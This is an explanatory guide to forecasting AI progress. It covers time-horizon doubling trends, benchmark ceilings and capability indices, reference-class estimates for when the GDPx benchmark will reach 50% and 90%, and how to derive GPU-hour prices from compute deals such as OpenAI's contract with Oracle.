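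According to Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, the update finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The article gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart. The longer tasks in the new suite should make estimates of the strongest models' horizons less uncertain.

The update also tests work that needs judgement, and the models did worse on it. In one task, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

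Models have improved on these tasks too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But a forecaster can't calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Companies can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. This is harder for work like choosing a research direction, where success is vague or slow to appear. A time horizon from automatically scored tasks is therefore a reasonable anchor for future results on similar tasks, but a much weaker one for research as a whole.

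### Scores with a ceiling

Percentage scores can't grow exponentially for long, because they run into 100%. The usual solution is an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as it approaches its ceiling. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

score = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate and t₀ is the date when the score reaches half the ceiling. If L is 100%, the curve becomes a straight line on the logit scale, and the forecaster can fit it like any other line.

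Suppose the best score on a test rises from 20% in January to 40% in July, which is a rise from −1.39 to −0.41 in logits. Another rise of the same size in logits gives 64% the following January, and one more gives 83% that July. A straight line through the percentages gives similar values, 60% and 80%, but soon passes 100% (own arithmetic).

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can put the ceiling on scores below 100%, and early scores contain almost no information about that ceiling. The table shows two invented benchmarks with the same starting score and the same growth rate, k = 0.15 per month.

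| Month | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| 12 | 11.0% | 10.1% |
| 24 | 43% | 30% |
| 36 | 82% | 45% |

After a year, the curves are less than one percentage point apart (own arithmetic). On a test with 50 problems, a score near 10% has a standard deviation of about four points, so nobody could tell which curve the benchmark was on. Yet the forecasts for month 36 differ by 37 points. A forecaster who has only low scores should estimate the ceiling separately, for example by checking a sample of the answers for errors, rather than fit it to the scores.

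Forecasts also need to account for a benchmark's floor, which is the score from random guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is 25%, so a model at 30% is only five points above it.

### Capability indices

Many benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models approach the ceiling. A capability index gets around this by combining results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assumes that:

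score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's success curve. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The fitting procedure searches for the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. Two models that were never scored on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

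Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The procedure doesn't use release dates, but the frontier still rises roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

A forecaster can use the index to predict scores on a single benchmark. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.8 and a slope of 4, the formula gives GPT-5 a score of 35%. A year later, with the frontier at 3.2, it gives a frontier model 83% (own arithmetic). Such forecasts are riskier for a new benchmark. Ho and colleagues think the index somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost every model is still on the flat lower part of the curve. If so, the forecast will be too low.

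To make the scale easier to interpret, they relate it to METR's horizons:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The result is in minutes and comes to about three hours for GPT-5. The relationship explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles about every 4.1 months. A footnote in the paper has the same figure, though the main text gives "around 5 months".

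Ho and colleagues also give what they call a naive forecast for October 2028, in which the frontier reaches about 4.4 units and a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The number of weeks deserves caution. Putting 4.4 into their formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours or 11 weeks of continuous time (own arithmetic), and neither matches 17. Small changes in the inputs also have large effects this far out, and the forecast extends the formula from horizons of a few hours to horizons of months.

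The published scores also allow a rough backtest. In mid-2024, the highest-scoring model in the paper's list of notable models was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.81. It scored 0.21 units higher than GPT-4, which came out 15 months earlier. A forecaster who continued that trend would have expected a score of about 2.0 by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 2.65. The forecast would have been 0.64 units too low, or 3.4 doublings of the time horizon (own arithmetic). In late 2024, companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the forecaster could not have predicted this from the earlier scores. The test is slightly artificial because the scores come from a fit that includes later data, but that can't explain a miss of this size.

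Like any single number, the index doesn't show where companies specialise. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicts and worse on one that uses images. The index is therefore a better anchor for general progress than for one company's results in one field.

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version on a different scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose top score has recently risen by about 14 to 15 points a year. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. Together these imply that the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.3 months (own arithmetic), close to the 4.1 months from Ho and colleagues and the 4.3 months, or 131 days, in METR's data since 2023. This agreement is a good reason to prefer the 2023 window to the other two, though the three estimates aren't independent, because both conversions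 rely on METR's horizons and much the same models.

A high index score also doesn't show that a model can do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models, which top Epoch's index, fell short of Epoch's standard for employees on real tasks.

### Constant or accelerating growth

Everything so far assumes a constant doubling time. Some forecasters think that the doubling time is itself shrinking, which makes growth faster than exponential.

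Over one year, the forecast is about the same whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. Suppose the doubling time is now four months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After a year the horizon has doubled about 3.4 times, against 3 at a constant rate, so it is about 30% higher. After two years it has doubled about 8.7 times, against 6, and is about 6.5 times as high. The formula breaks down at 40 months, because it implies infinitely many doublings by then (own arithmetic).

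METR's doubling times get shorter as the window gets more recent, which suggests that progress has accelerated. The points in the earlier fit also lie above the line at the start, below it in the middle and above it again at the end, as they would if the true path curved upward. Epoch AI also found that progress had sped up on three measures.

Doublings of task length may not represent equal gains in capability, which complicates projection. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's horizons without assuming that each doubling adds the same difficulty for an AI. In the new estimates, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

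Horizons grew faster on the harder stretch than on the easy one, the opposite of what we would expect on that basis. From GPT-4 to Claude Sonnet 3.7, as the record rose from 3.5 minutes to 60, a doubling took about 174 days on average. From Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.5, it took about 113 days (own arithmetic). This makes it more likely that the speed-up was real and not an effect of the scale.

But with so few data points, a single jump in the rate of progress looks much like continuous acceleration. If reasoning models raised the growth rate once, in 2024, the right forecast is a constant doubling time, shorter than the old one. Epoch AI's evidence fits a single jump at least as well as it fits continuous acceleration. The three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies have focused their training and computers can check the answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration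 on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, but it has only about a year of data on that test from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a speedup.

The newest results are the hardest to interpret. Opus 4.6 had about twice the time horizon of GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier, but Lee says this might be a statistical artefact because Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus makes a similar case about Claude Mythos, the model that followed. Its time horizon alarmed many people, but it was close to the trend on Epoch's broader index. He also attributes much of the recent improvement to tools such as code interpreters, and a gain from adding a tool may not repeat.

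The strongest argument for continuing acceleration is that if AI systems speed up the research that produces the next AI systems, each generation should arrive sooner than the last. METR's study of Anthropic, as described in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), found that the company's internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out.

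However, progress may slow, because part of the speed-up since 2024 came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers. They could do this quickly while it used a small share of their computing. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as total computing does.

For a year or less, a reasonable central forecast assumes a constant doubling time of about four months, with a range that extends further above the forecast than below it. For two years or more, the main uncertainty is whether the doubling time will stay constant or shrink, so it is better to make a separate forecast for each case and state how likely each one is.

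## Using similar past cases as a check

Reference-class forecasting checks a projection against history. The forecaster collects past cases that resemble the present one (the reference class) and uses the spread of their outcomes as a forecast.

### The outside view

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Intuitive Prediction*, describe the method in five steps. The forecaster chooses a class, finds the distribution of its outcomes, and makes an intuitive estimate for the present case. The fourth step is to judge how well such intuitions have matched outcomes in the past, expressed as a correlation r. The fifth pulls the estimate towards the class average:

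corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Suppose similar benchmarks lasted 12 months on average, and a forecaster feels that a new one will last 30 months. If such feelings correlate with outcomes at 0.3, the corrected estimate is 12 + 0.3 × 18, or about 17 months (own arithmetic with invented numbers).

Lovallo and Kahneman (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, call forecasting from similar past cases the outside view and forecasting from the details of the case at hand the inside view. In their example, a team that included Kahneman was writing a school curriculum in Israel and expected to need between 18 and 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, had given an estimate as optimistic as everyone else's. He then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team took eight years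 to finish its curriculum.

The best-known data come from Bent Flyvbjerg's studies of infrastructure. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of them. After adjusting for inflation, the average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

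Flyvbjerg later helped turn such figures into guidance for the British Department for Transport. A rail planner who accepts a 50% risk of an overrun adds 40% to the estimate, and one who accepts only a 20% risk adds 57%. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui dispute the overrun figures, partly because the starting estimate often dates from long before the contract, and the project may have changed since. An AI forecaster has the same problem when choosing a start date for a benchmark's life.

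### How long will a new hard benchmark last?

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, introduced a test of AI agents on long professional tasks on 2 November. The test, also called GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and software engineering. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score had risen to 19.3% by 26 November, from GPT-6.2 Astra. When will the best score reach 50%, and when will it reach 90%?

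An obvious class is other benchmarks that were famous for being hard. Besides FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, which have already come up, there are ARC-AGI-2, an older set of reasoning puzzles, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* gives the early ARC-AGI-2 score. Buntz (2025), *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, gives the later one and the first score for Humanity's Last Exam. Buntz (2026), *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos*, gives the second Humanity's Last Exam score. Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives the middle score for FrontierMath.

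The scores start from different levels, so the table gives each rise in logits per month. On GDPx, a rise from 19.3% to 50% is 1.43 logits, and a rise from 19.3% to 90% is 3.63. The last two columns show how long these two rises would take at each benchmark's pace (own arithmetic).

| Benchmark | Best scores | Logits per month | GDPx at 50% (months) | GDPx at 90% (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025), 39.6% (April 2026), 97.6% (September 2026) | 0.47 | 3.0 | 7.6 |
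| ARC-AGI-2 | about 16% (August 2025), 54.2% (December 2025) | 0.46 | 3.1 | 7.9 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% (July 2026), 62.7% (September 2026) | 1.01 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.0% (December 2025), 56.8% (April 2026) | 0.16 | 9.0 | 22.8 |

If GDPx follows the median case, counting from 26 November 2026, it would reach 50% around the end of February 2027 and 90% in July 2027. But the slowest case took more than six times as long as the fastest.

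The individual paces are rough. The ARC-AGI-3 figure covers only 41 days and uses the Standard harness, and FrontierMath's last score comes from the corrected problem set. Several of the other figures are companies' own claims. The model that scored 56.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools scored 64.7% with them, and using the higher score would shorten the forecast time to reach 50% on GDPx from 9.0 months to 5.9.

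### How the class changes the answer

The past case closest in subject is probably *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's earlier test of professional work, which covers the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The best score at launch in September 2025 was 47.6%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. The best score rose to 70.9% in December and 84.9% in April 2026. The average rise was 0.26 logits per month, and at that rate GDPx would reach 50% after 5.5 months and 90% after 14 (own arithmetic).

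GDPval is only partly similar to GDPx, though. A GDPval score measures how a model's work compares with a professional's, while a GDPx score is closer to a share of tasks solved. GDPx agents may also have to search thousands of files for what they need, whereas models taking GDPval produce a document in one go.

A much wider class gives a different picture. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and found 29 of them saturated. In their usage, a saturated benchmark is one that can no longer separate the best models, whatever their scores. Their index is:

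saturation = exp(−(gap / SE)²)

The gap is the difference between the first and fifth scores, and SE is its standard error. Akhtar and colleagues calculate SE as if a test with n questions had only √n, so that huge tests don't dominate the results. They count a benchmark as saturated at 0.7 or above.

By this measure, GDPx was already saturated when it was released. On SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard from early November, the first- and fifth-place scores were 12.0% and 8.5%, which gives an index of 0.91. By late November they were 19.3% and 10.9%, and the index had fallen to 0.67. If the formula used all 206 tasks instead of √206, the early November index would have been 0.25 (own arithmetic). Akhtar and colleagues call tight clustering at a low level stagnation, and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation. Their 29 out of 60 is therefore not the share of benchmarks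 that AI has solved, and can't be used directly to answer a question about reaching 90%.

In the study, 42.9% of benchmarks less than 24 months old were saturated, against 54.5% of those older than 60 months. If every benchmark faced the same monthly risk, and the young group averaged one year old, about 94% would be saturated after five years (own arithmetic). The much smaller rise suggests that some benchmarks saturate quickly and others remain unsaturated for years. The evidence is weak, because the age trend isn't statistically significant and the study compares benchmarks of different ages at one point in time rather than tracking the same ones.

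People who work with benchmarks give shorter general estimates of how long benchmarks last. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* says most saturate within months and very good ones last a year or two. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

#### Benchmarks that nobody has solved yet

An average of completed lifetimes leaves out every benchmark that is still unsolved. Statisticians call these cases censored, meaning that the forecaster knows the minimum lifetime but not the final one.

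Averaging only the solved benchmarks can understate how long benchmarks last. Suppose models solved three benchmarks after 8, 10 and 12 months, and two others remain unsolved after 20 and 24 months. The three solved benchmarks lasted 10 months on average. All five were open to attempts for a combined 74 months, in which three were solved, or one per 24.7 months. If the risk of being solved is constant, the average lifetime is nearly 25 months, about two and a half times the average for the solved benchmarks alone (own arithmetic with invented numbers).

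Measuring pace, as the table does, avoids part of this problem because pace can be measured before a benchmark is saturated. But it assumes that scores will keep rising at the same pace. Progress could be much slower near the end if the highest achievable score is below 100% or a few tasks are extremely hard.

An "unsolved" label can also go out of date quickly. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. In April 2026, Mint listed scores of 93.5%, 95.0% and 98.0% on the first version of ARC-AGI, for models from three companies.

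#### Famous benchmarks

The table includes these four benchmarks because people talk about them, and a sudden jump in scores is one reason they do. A benchmark whose scores rose slowly over three years, or one that everyone forgot, would not have come to mind. Scores in this class therefore probably rose faster than scores on hard benchmarks in general.

Akhtar and colleagues warn that their sample may contain too many widely adopted tests. Benchmarks they drew from companies' reports had to appear in at least five of them. Within the sample, more-cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the link was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for age, so fame seems to matter little. That is mildly reassuring about comparing famous tests with slightly less famous ones, but it isn't evidence about tests too obscure to enter the sample.

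### Placing GDPx in the class

Adding GDPval to the four hard benchmarks gives five cases. Their geometric mean, which suits lifetimes that differ by ratios, is 3.7 months to reach 50% and 9.3 months to reach 90% (own arithmetic). The forecaster should depart from these figures only for reasons that can be written down, because an unexplained adjustment brings back the inside view.

The most concrete reason is that GDPx scores may have a ceiling. At launch, nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, where the main leaderboard gives no partial credit. If both fields stayed at zero and all 11 fields counted equally, no model could score above 82%. Reaching 50% would then take 4.2 months, about 14% longer, and reaching 90% would be impossible (own arithmetic).

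Safety filters may lower the ceiling on scores further. Kan and colleagues say that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lost points because filters sometimes blocked them in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. They also publish a ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in finance and law, and they accept that either ranking could be the right one. Forecasters therefore have to state which ranking they are predicting.

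Who wrote the tasks could make scores rise more slowly or more quickly. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and specialists helped write GDPx. But Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* points out that the 14 firms that supplied the tasks sell training data to AI companies. If developers buy similar tasks to train on, scores could rise quickly. There is no usable number for either effect, so it is better to leave the estimate unchanged and keep the range wide.

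Tamindir also reports that SemiAnalysis will update the test every three to six months. A harder version may replace the first before any score on it reaches 90%, so the forecast should predict the score on version 1.0 and specify what happens if SemiAnalysis stops running that version.

### Every case belongs to many classes

GDPx can be classed with hard benchmarks, tests of professional work, tests of agents, small tests or products of commercial research firms, and the data don't show which class is right. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which goes back at least to John Venn in the nineteenth century. A forecaster who wants a particular answer can often find a class that gives it.

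Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest reference class with reliable statistics. This rules out some bad choices, but narrower classes contain fewer cases. For example, "broad tests of professional work by AI" contains GDPval and perhaps one or two others, too few to form a distribution.

A more practical reply is to use several classes, weight them by how closely they resemble the case, and report how far apart they are. If a forecaster gives GDPval half the weight and divides the rest equally among the other four, the estimate for 50% rises from 3.7 months to 4.3, before any adjustment for the ceiling. The individual cases range from 1.4 to 9.0 months, so the choice of weights matters much less than the spread (own arithmetic).

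Weighting several classes of past cases doesn't solve the philosophical problem of which class to use, because the weights are still a judgement. But it makes that judgement visible, so another forecaster can change the weights and see whether the conclusion changes. The choice of weights matters most when the plausible classes barely overlap. An average would then describe none of them, so it is better to present the separate answers.

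### Combining a class forecast with a trend

The best score on GDPx itself rose from 12% to 19.3% in 24 days. If it continued at that pace, with the same 82% ceiling, it would reach 50% in 2.2 months, compared with the 4.2 months estimated from similar past cases.

The usual way to combine two forecasts is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, so that the more precise one counts for more:

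weight of the class forecast = (1/σ_c²) / (1/σ_c² + 1/σ_t²)

Here σ_c and σ_t are the standard deviations, on the log scale, of the errors in the class forecast and the trend forecast.

The five cases have a standard deviation of 0.69 in natural logs, or 0.76 after allowing for the error in an average of only five. The standard deviation for the trend should be larger, because the trend is based on two scores from a month when both OpenAI and Anthropic released new frontier models, and most months won't have two such releases. Setting it at 1.0, which means a typical error of a factor of 2.7, is a judgement, but a smaller value would be hard to defend.

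1. The class gets 1/0.76² = 1.73 and the trend gets 1/1.0² = 1, so the class has 63% of the weight.
2. The weighted average of the logs is 0.63 × ln(4.2) + 0.37 × ln(2.2) = 1.19, or about 3.3 months.
3. The combined standard deviation is 1/√(1.73 + 1) = 0.61, which gives an 80% range of 1.5 to 7.2 months.

The central forecast is that the best GDPx score will reach 50% in early March 2027 (all own arithmetic).

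The third step assumes that the errors in the two forecasts are independent, which is unlikely because a general slowdown in AI progress would make both forecasts too early. It is safer to publish a range that assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the errors. The standard deviation is then 0.74, and the range widens to about 1.3 to 8.5 months, or from early January to early August 2027 (own arithmetic).

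Before averaging, the forecaster should also check whether the forecasts are compatible. Forecasts with errors this large can easily differ by a factor of two. But if they differ by a factor of 50, at least one probably rests on a mistake, and averaging would hide it.

### Events that have never happened

Some questions have no completed cases. Nobody has built an AI system that can do all the work people do, so there are no past dates to compare a forecast with. Davidson (2021), a report on "semi-informative priors" for the funder Open Philanthropy, treats the effort to build one as a run of failed attempts.

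Each year of AI research is a trial with an unknown chance of success. The forecaster chooses a probability p for the first trial and updates it after n failures:

chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (1/p + n)

With p = 1/2, this is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from past trials. That value would mean that researchers had an even chance of succeeding in their first year, which is absurd. Davidson instead bases p on broad reference classes, such as ambitious goals that a serious scientific field was pursuing, and settles on a central value of about 1/300.

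By 2020, there had been 64 failed years since the field began in 1956. That made the chance for the next year 1/(300 + 64), or about 0.27%, and the chance over the 16 years to 2036 about 4%. Over the same period, Laplace's value would have given 20%, and a p of 1/1,000 would have given 1.5% (own arithmetic for these two figures). Even after 64 failures, the answer depends heavily on the reference class used to choose p.

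Davidson also counts trials by growth in research effort or computing instead of by years. When these inputs grow quickly, the same period contains many more trials. His overall estimate for 2036 was about 8%.

The method deliberately ignores how capable current systems look, so it is a useful starting point but a poor final forecast. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher should be able to name the evidence, such as time horizons, that moved them from the prior estimate. A fair objection is that years of research aren't interchangeable trials, because a field gets closer to its goal as it learns. Counting trials by inputs instead of years only partly answers that objection.

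### Technology costs as a class

The natural reference class for the price of computing is the cost history of other technologies. Moore's law, in its general form, holds that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law instead links the decline to experience, with cost falling by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik, 2013) tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies. It fitted each formula to the early part of a series and compared the resulting forecasts with later costs. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to separate because production tended to grow exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost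 falls by 10.6% a year, and both laws fit perfectly.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. If cumulative production starts doubling every year, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall 20% a year, while a Moore's-law forecast stays at 10.6%. After three years, a product that cost $100 would cost $51 under Wright's law and $72 under Moore's law (own arithmetic). Both forecasts are therefore worth calculating during a boom in chip building.

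The selection problem also applies here, because Farmer and Lafond left out technologies that failed to improve. A forecast for a technology that may not improve should include those failures, which makes the expected fall in cost smaller and the range wider.

Both laws describe the cost of making something, but rental prices can move differently. The number of chips available for rent is nearly fixed for months at a time, because new chips need factories, buildings and electricity. If demand rises during those months, customers bid up rents even while the cost of making a chip falls. If demand drops, an owner who has already paid for the chips may accept any rent that covers the running costs. Over several years, competition should pull rents towards the full cost of supplying computing. Past trends in technology costs are therefore a reasonable check on long-range forecasts of GPU-hour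 prices, but a poor guide to next year's prices.

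## Reading a compute deal as a price

A forecast of what compute will cost next year needs a recent price to start from. News reports of large deals seem an obvious place to find one, but most of them give only a total, such as "$300 billion". A total combines the price with the amount bought, so two companies could both sign $1 billion deals and pay very different amounts for an hour of the same chip. To get a price, the forecaster has to divide:

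price per GPU-hour = total payment / (number of GPUs × hours in the term)

The total is usually public, but the other two numbers often aren't. Several other terms of the deal also affect what the result means.

| What to find out | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Chip | An hour on a newer chip usually does more work |
| Quantity | Reports may give gigawatts of power instead of a number of chips |
| Term | Short and long contracts have different prices |
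| Start of delivery | A deal signed today may set the price of chips that arrive in two years |
| What is included | Electricity, networking, staff and tax may cost extra |
| Firm or optional volume | "Up to" describes a maximum, which the buyer may never reach |
| Prepayment | Paying early costs the buyer interest |
| Seller's investment in the buyer | It can hide a discount |

A contract's length matters most when prices are moving. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* gives figures for Nvidia's B200 chip from the research firm Silicon Data. Between May and November 2026, the price rose 28% for immediate rental, 22% for a 12-month contract and 14% for a 24-month contract. A forecaster who compared a short rental in May with a two-year contract in November would confuse the change in price over time with the price difference between contract lengths.

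Prepayment raises the real cost of compute without changing the stated price. According to Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market*, many smaller companies that buy or rent compute pay double-digit interest rates. At 12% interest, paying a year's rent upfront instead of monthly costs about 6% more, so a price of $2.00 an hour is effectively about $2.12 (own arithmetic). Prepayment terms also vary between customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* describes a proposal for the Chinese AI company Moonshot to pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer.

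Sellers sometimes invest in their buyers, too. In early 2026 Nvidia was close to completing a $30 billion investment in OpenAI, according to StartupCafe's *OpenAI estimează cheltuieli de 600 miliarde dolari pentru capacitate de calcul*. An investment at a fair price doesn't change what the compute costs. But if a seller charges $10 billion for chips and pays the buyer $3 billion for shares worth only $2 billion, the buyer in effect receives a $1 billion discount that the $10 billion headline price doesn't show.

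### A Chinese quote for H200 servers

In September 2026, Shanghai Metals Market, a Chinese company that reports commodity prices, described a request from a technology firm in South China. The firm wanted to rent up to ten units of Nvidia's H200 chip, available immediately, for less than 134,000 yuan per month. A provider in North China said the budget was workable.

The first thing to check is the unit. The price makes sense only if a unit is a server with eight GPUs, the form in which Lenovo Press lists the H200 board. If a unit were a single GPU, the rent per GPU would be eight times as high, at about 186 yuan an hour. Purchase prices support the server reading. In the same month, Shanghai Metals Market priced a complete H200 server at 5.45 million yuan, or about 41 months of rent at 134,000 yuan a month. The ratio is almost the same for the older H100, where a sale quote of 3.4 million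 yuan equals 40 months at the top rent of 85,000 yuan (own arithmetic).

A 30-day month has 720 hours, so the conversion is:

134,000 / (8 × 720) = 23.3 yuan per GPU-hour

The data provider seems to use the same convention. Shanghai Metals Market's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* (2026) converts a monthly rent of 13,500 yuan for an eight-chip server to 2.34 yuan per chip per hour, which also implies 720 hours. At the exchange rate implied by Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026), about 6.75 yuan per dollar, the quote comes to about $3.45 per GPU-hour (own arithmetic). The customer pays for every rented hour, used or not, so one who keeps the chips busy 70% of the time pays about 33 yuan per hour of use.

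The same market report says of the H100 sale quote that "a single quote is not enough to reflect the overall market level". It doesn't repeat this warning for the H200 budget, and even suggests that 134,000 yuan may become a reference level. But the warning applies equally to the budget, which is the most that one buyer wanted to pay for at most 80 GPUs and isn't a price until a seller accepts it. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000* reports that later that month another buyer offered 100,000 yuan a month for an H100 server on a three-month term, 18% above the top of the usual range, and found no supply.

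Other quotes show how the H200 budget compared with market prices. The August figures come from Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* (2026), and the October figure comes from its later notice.

| Date in 2026 | Type of figure | Yuan per server per month | Yuan per GPU-hour (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 6 August | Usual range | 120,000 to 135,000 | 20.8 to 23.4 |
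| 6 August | One provider's price | 140,000 | 24.3 |
| 9 September | Buyers' offers | Over 140,000 | Over 24.3 |
| September | One buyer's budget | Under 134,000 | Under 23.3 |
| 16 October | Reported lease of 128 servers | About 127,000 | About 22.0 |

The October figure is the best anchor of the five because it describes a completed lease of more than 1,000 GPUs, although the price still comes from the sales channel. The October price includes 6% value-added tax, but the September report doesn't specify whether the budget did. The October rent is 5% lower than the September budget if both include tax, and 11% lower if the budget excluded it (own arithmetic).

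Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index"* (2026) sets out standard terms that are a useful model for recording such quotes. They specify a whole eight-GPU server, leased for at least one month and delivered within two weeks, at a price that includes electricity but not operating staff. Extras can add significantly to the price. One provider charged 11,500 yuan a month for a server with a cheaper chip and a further 1,000 yuan for fast networking, an increase of about 9%.

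Even a well-documented Chinese price is weak evidence of prices elsewhere, because US export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy. Tom's Hardware reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sold for $2.8 million in China, compared with about $600,000 internationally. The H200 quote is therefore a reasonable anchor for H200 rents in China but a poor one for rents in Texas.

### The OpenAI and Oracle contract

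In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed a contract to buy $300 billion of computing infrastructure from Oracle over roughly five years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025). The deal covers 4.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and, according to TechSpot, takes effect in 2027. Fortune (2025) instead describes it as "up to" 4.5 gigawatts worth "more than" $300 billion.

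The total doesn't seem to have changed much since. *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, still put the contract at about $300 billion in November 2026.

If all the capacity is available for the full five years, the contract covers 4.5 × 5 = 22.5 gigawatt-years, at $13.3 billion each. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives $1.52 per hour for each kilowatt of capacity.

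Converting this to a price per GPU-hour requires knowing how much power each GPU needs, which the reported terms don't include. Lenovo Press lists the H200 at up to 700 watts, but that covers only the chip. A data centre also needs power for other processors, networking and cooling, and newer chips may draw more. A reasonable assumption is 2 kilowatts per GPU in total, or 500,000 GPUs per gigawatt. At $1.52 per kilowatt-hour, the price is then about $3.04 per GPU-hour.

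The table changes one assumption at a time (all own arithmetic).

| Assumption | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Starting case: 2 kW per GPU, full capacity for five years | $3.04 |
| Each GPU needs 1.4 kW | $2.13 |
| Each GPU needs 3 kW | $4.57 |
| The contract provides full capacity for eight years | $1.90 |
| Capacity arrives evenly over the first three of the five years | $4.35 |
| OpenAI pays in full but gets only 3.5 GW | $3.91 |
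| OpenAI uses the GPUs 80% of the time | $3.81 |

The eight-year case is plausible because Moerdler says OpenAI's big cloud contracts usually run five to eight years. A gradual start is almost certain for a project of this size, but it raises the price only if OpenAI pays for capacity it doesn't have yet, or if the total stays fixed and the contract ends on a set date. If each batch of chips comes with its own five-year term, the price goes back to $3.04 and payments continue for longer.

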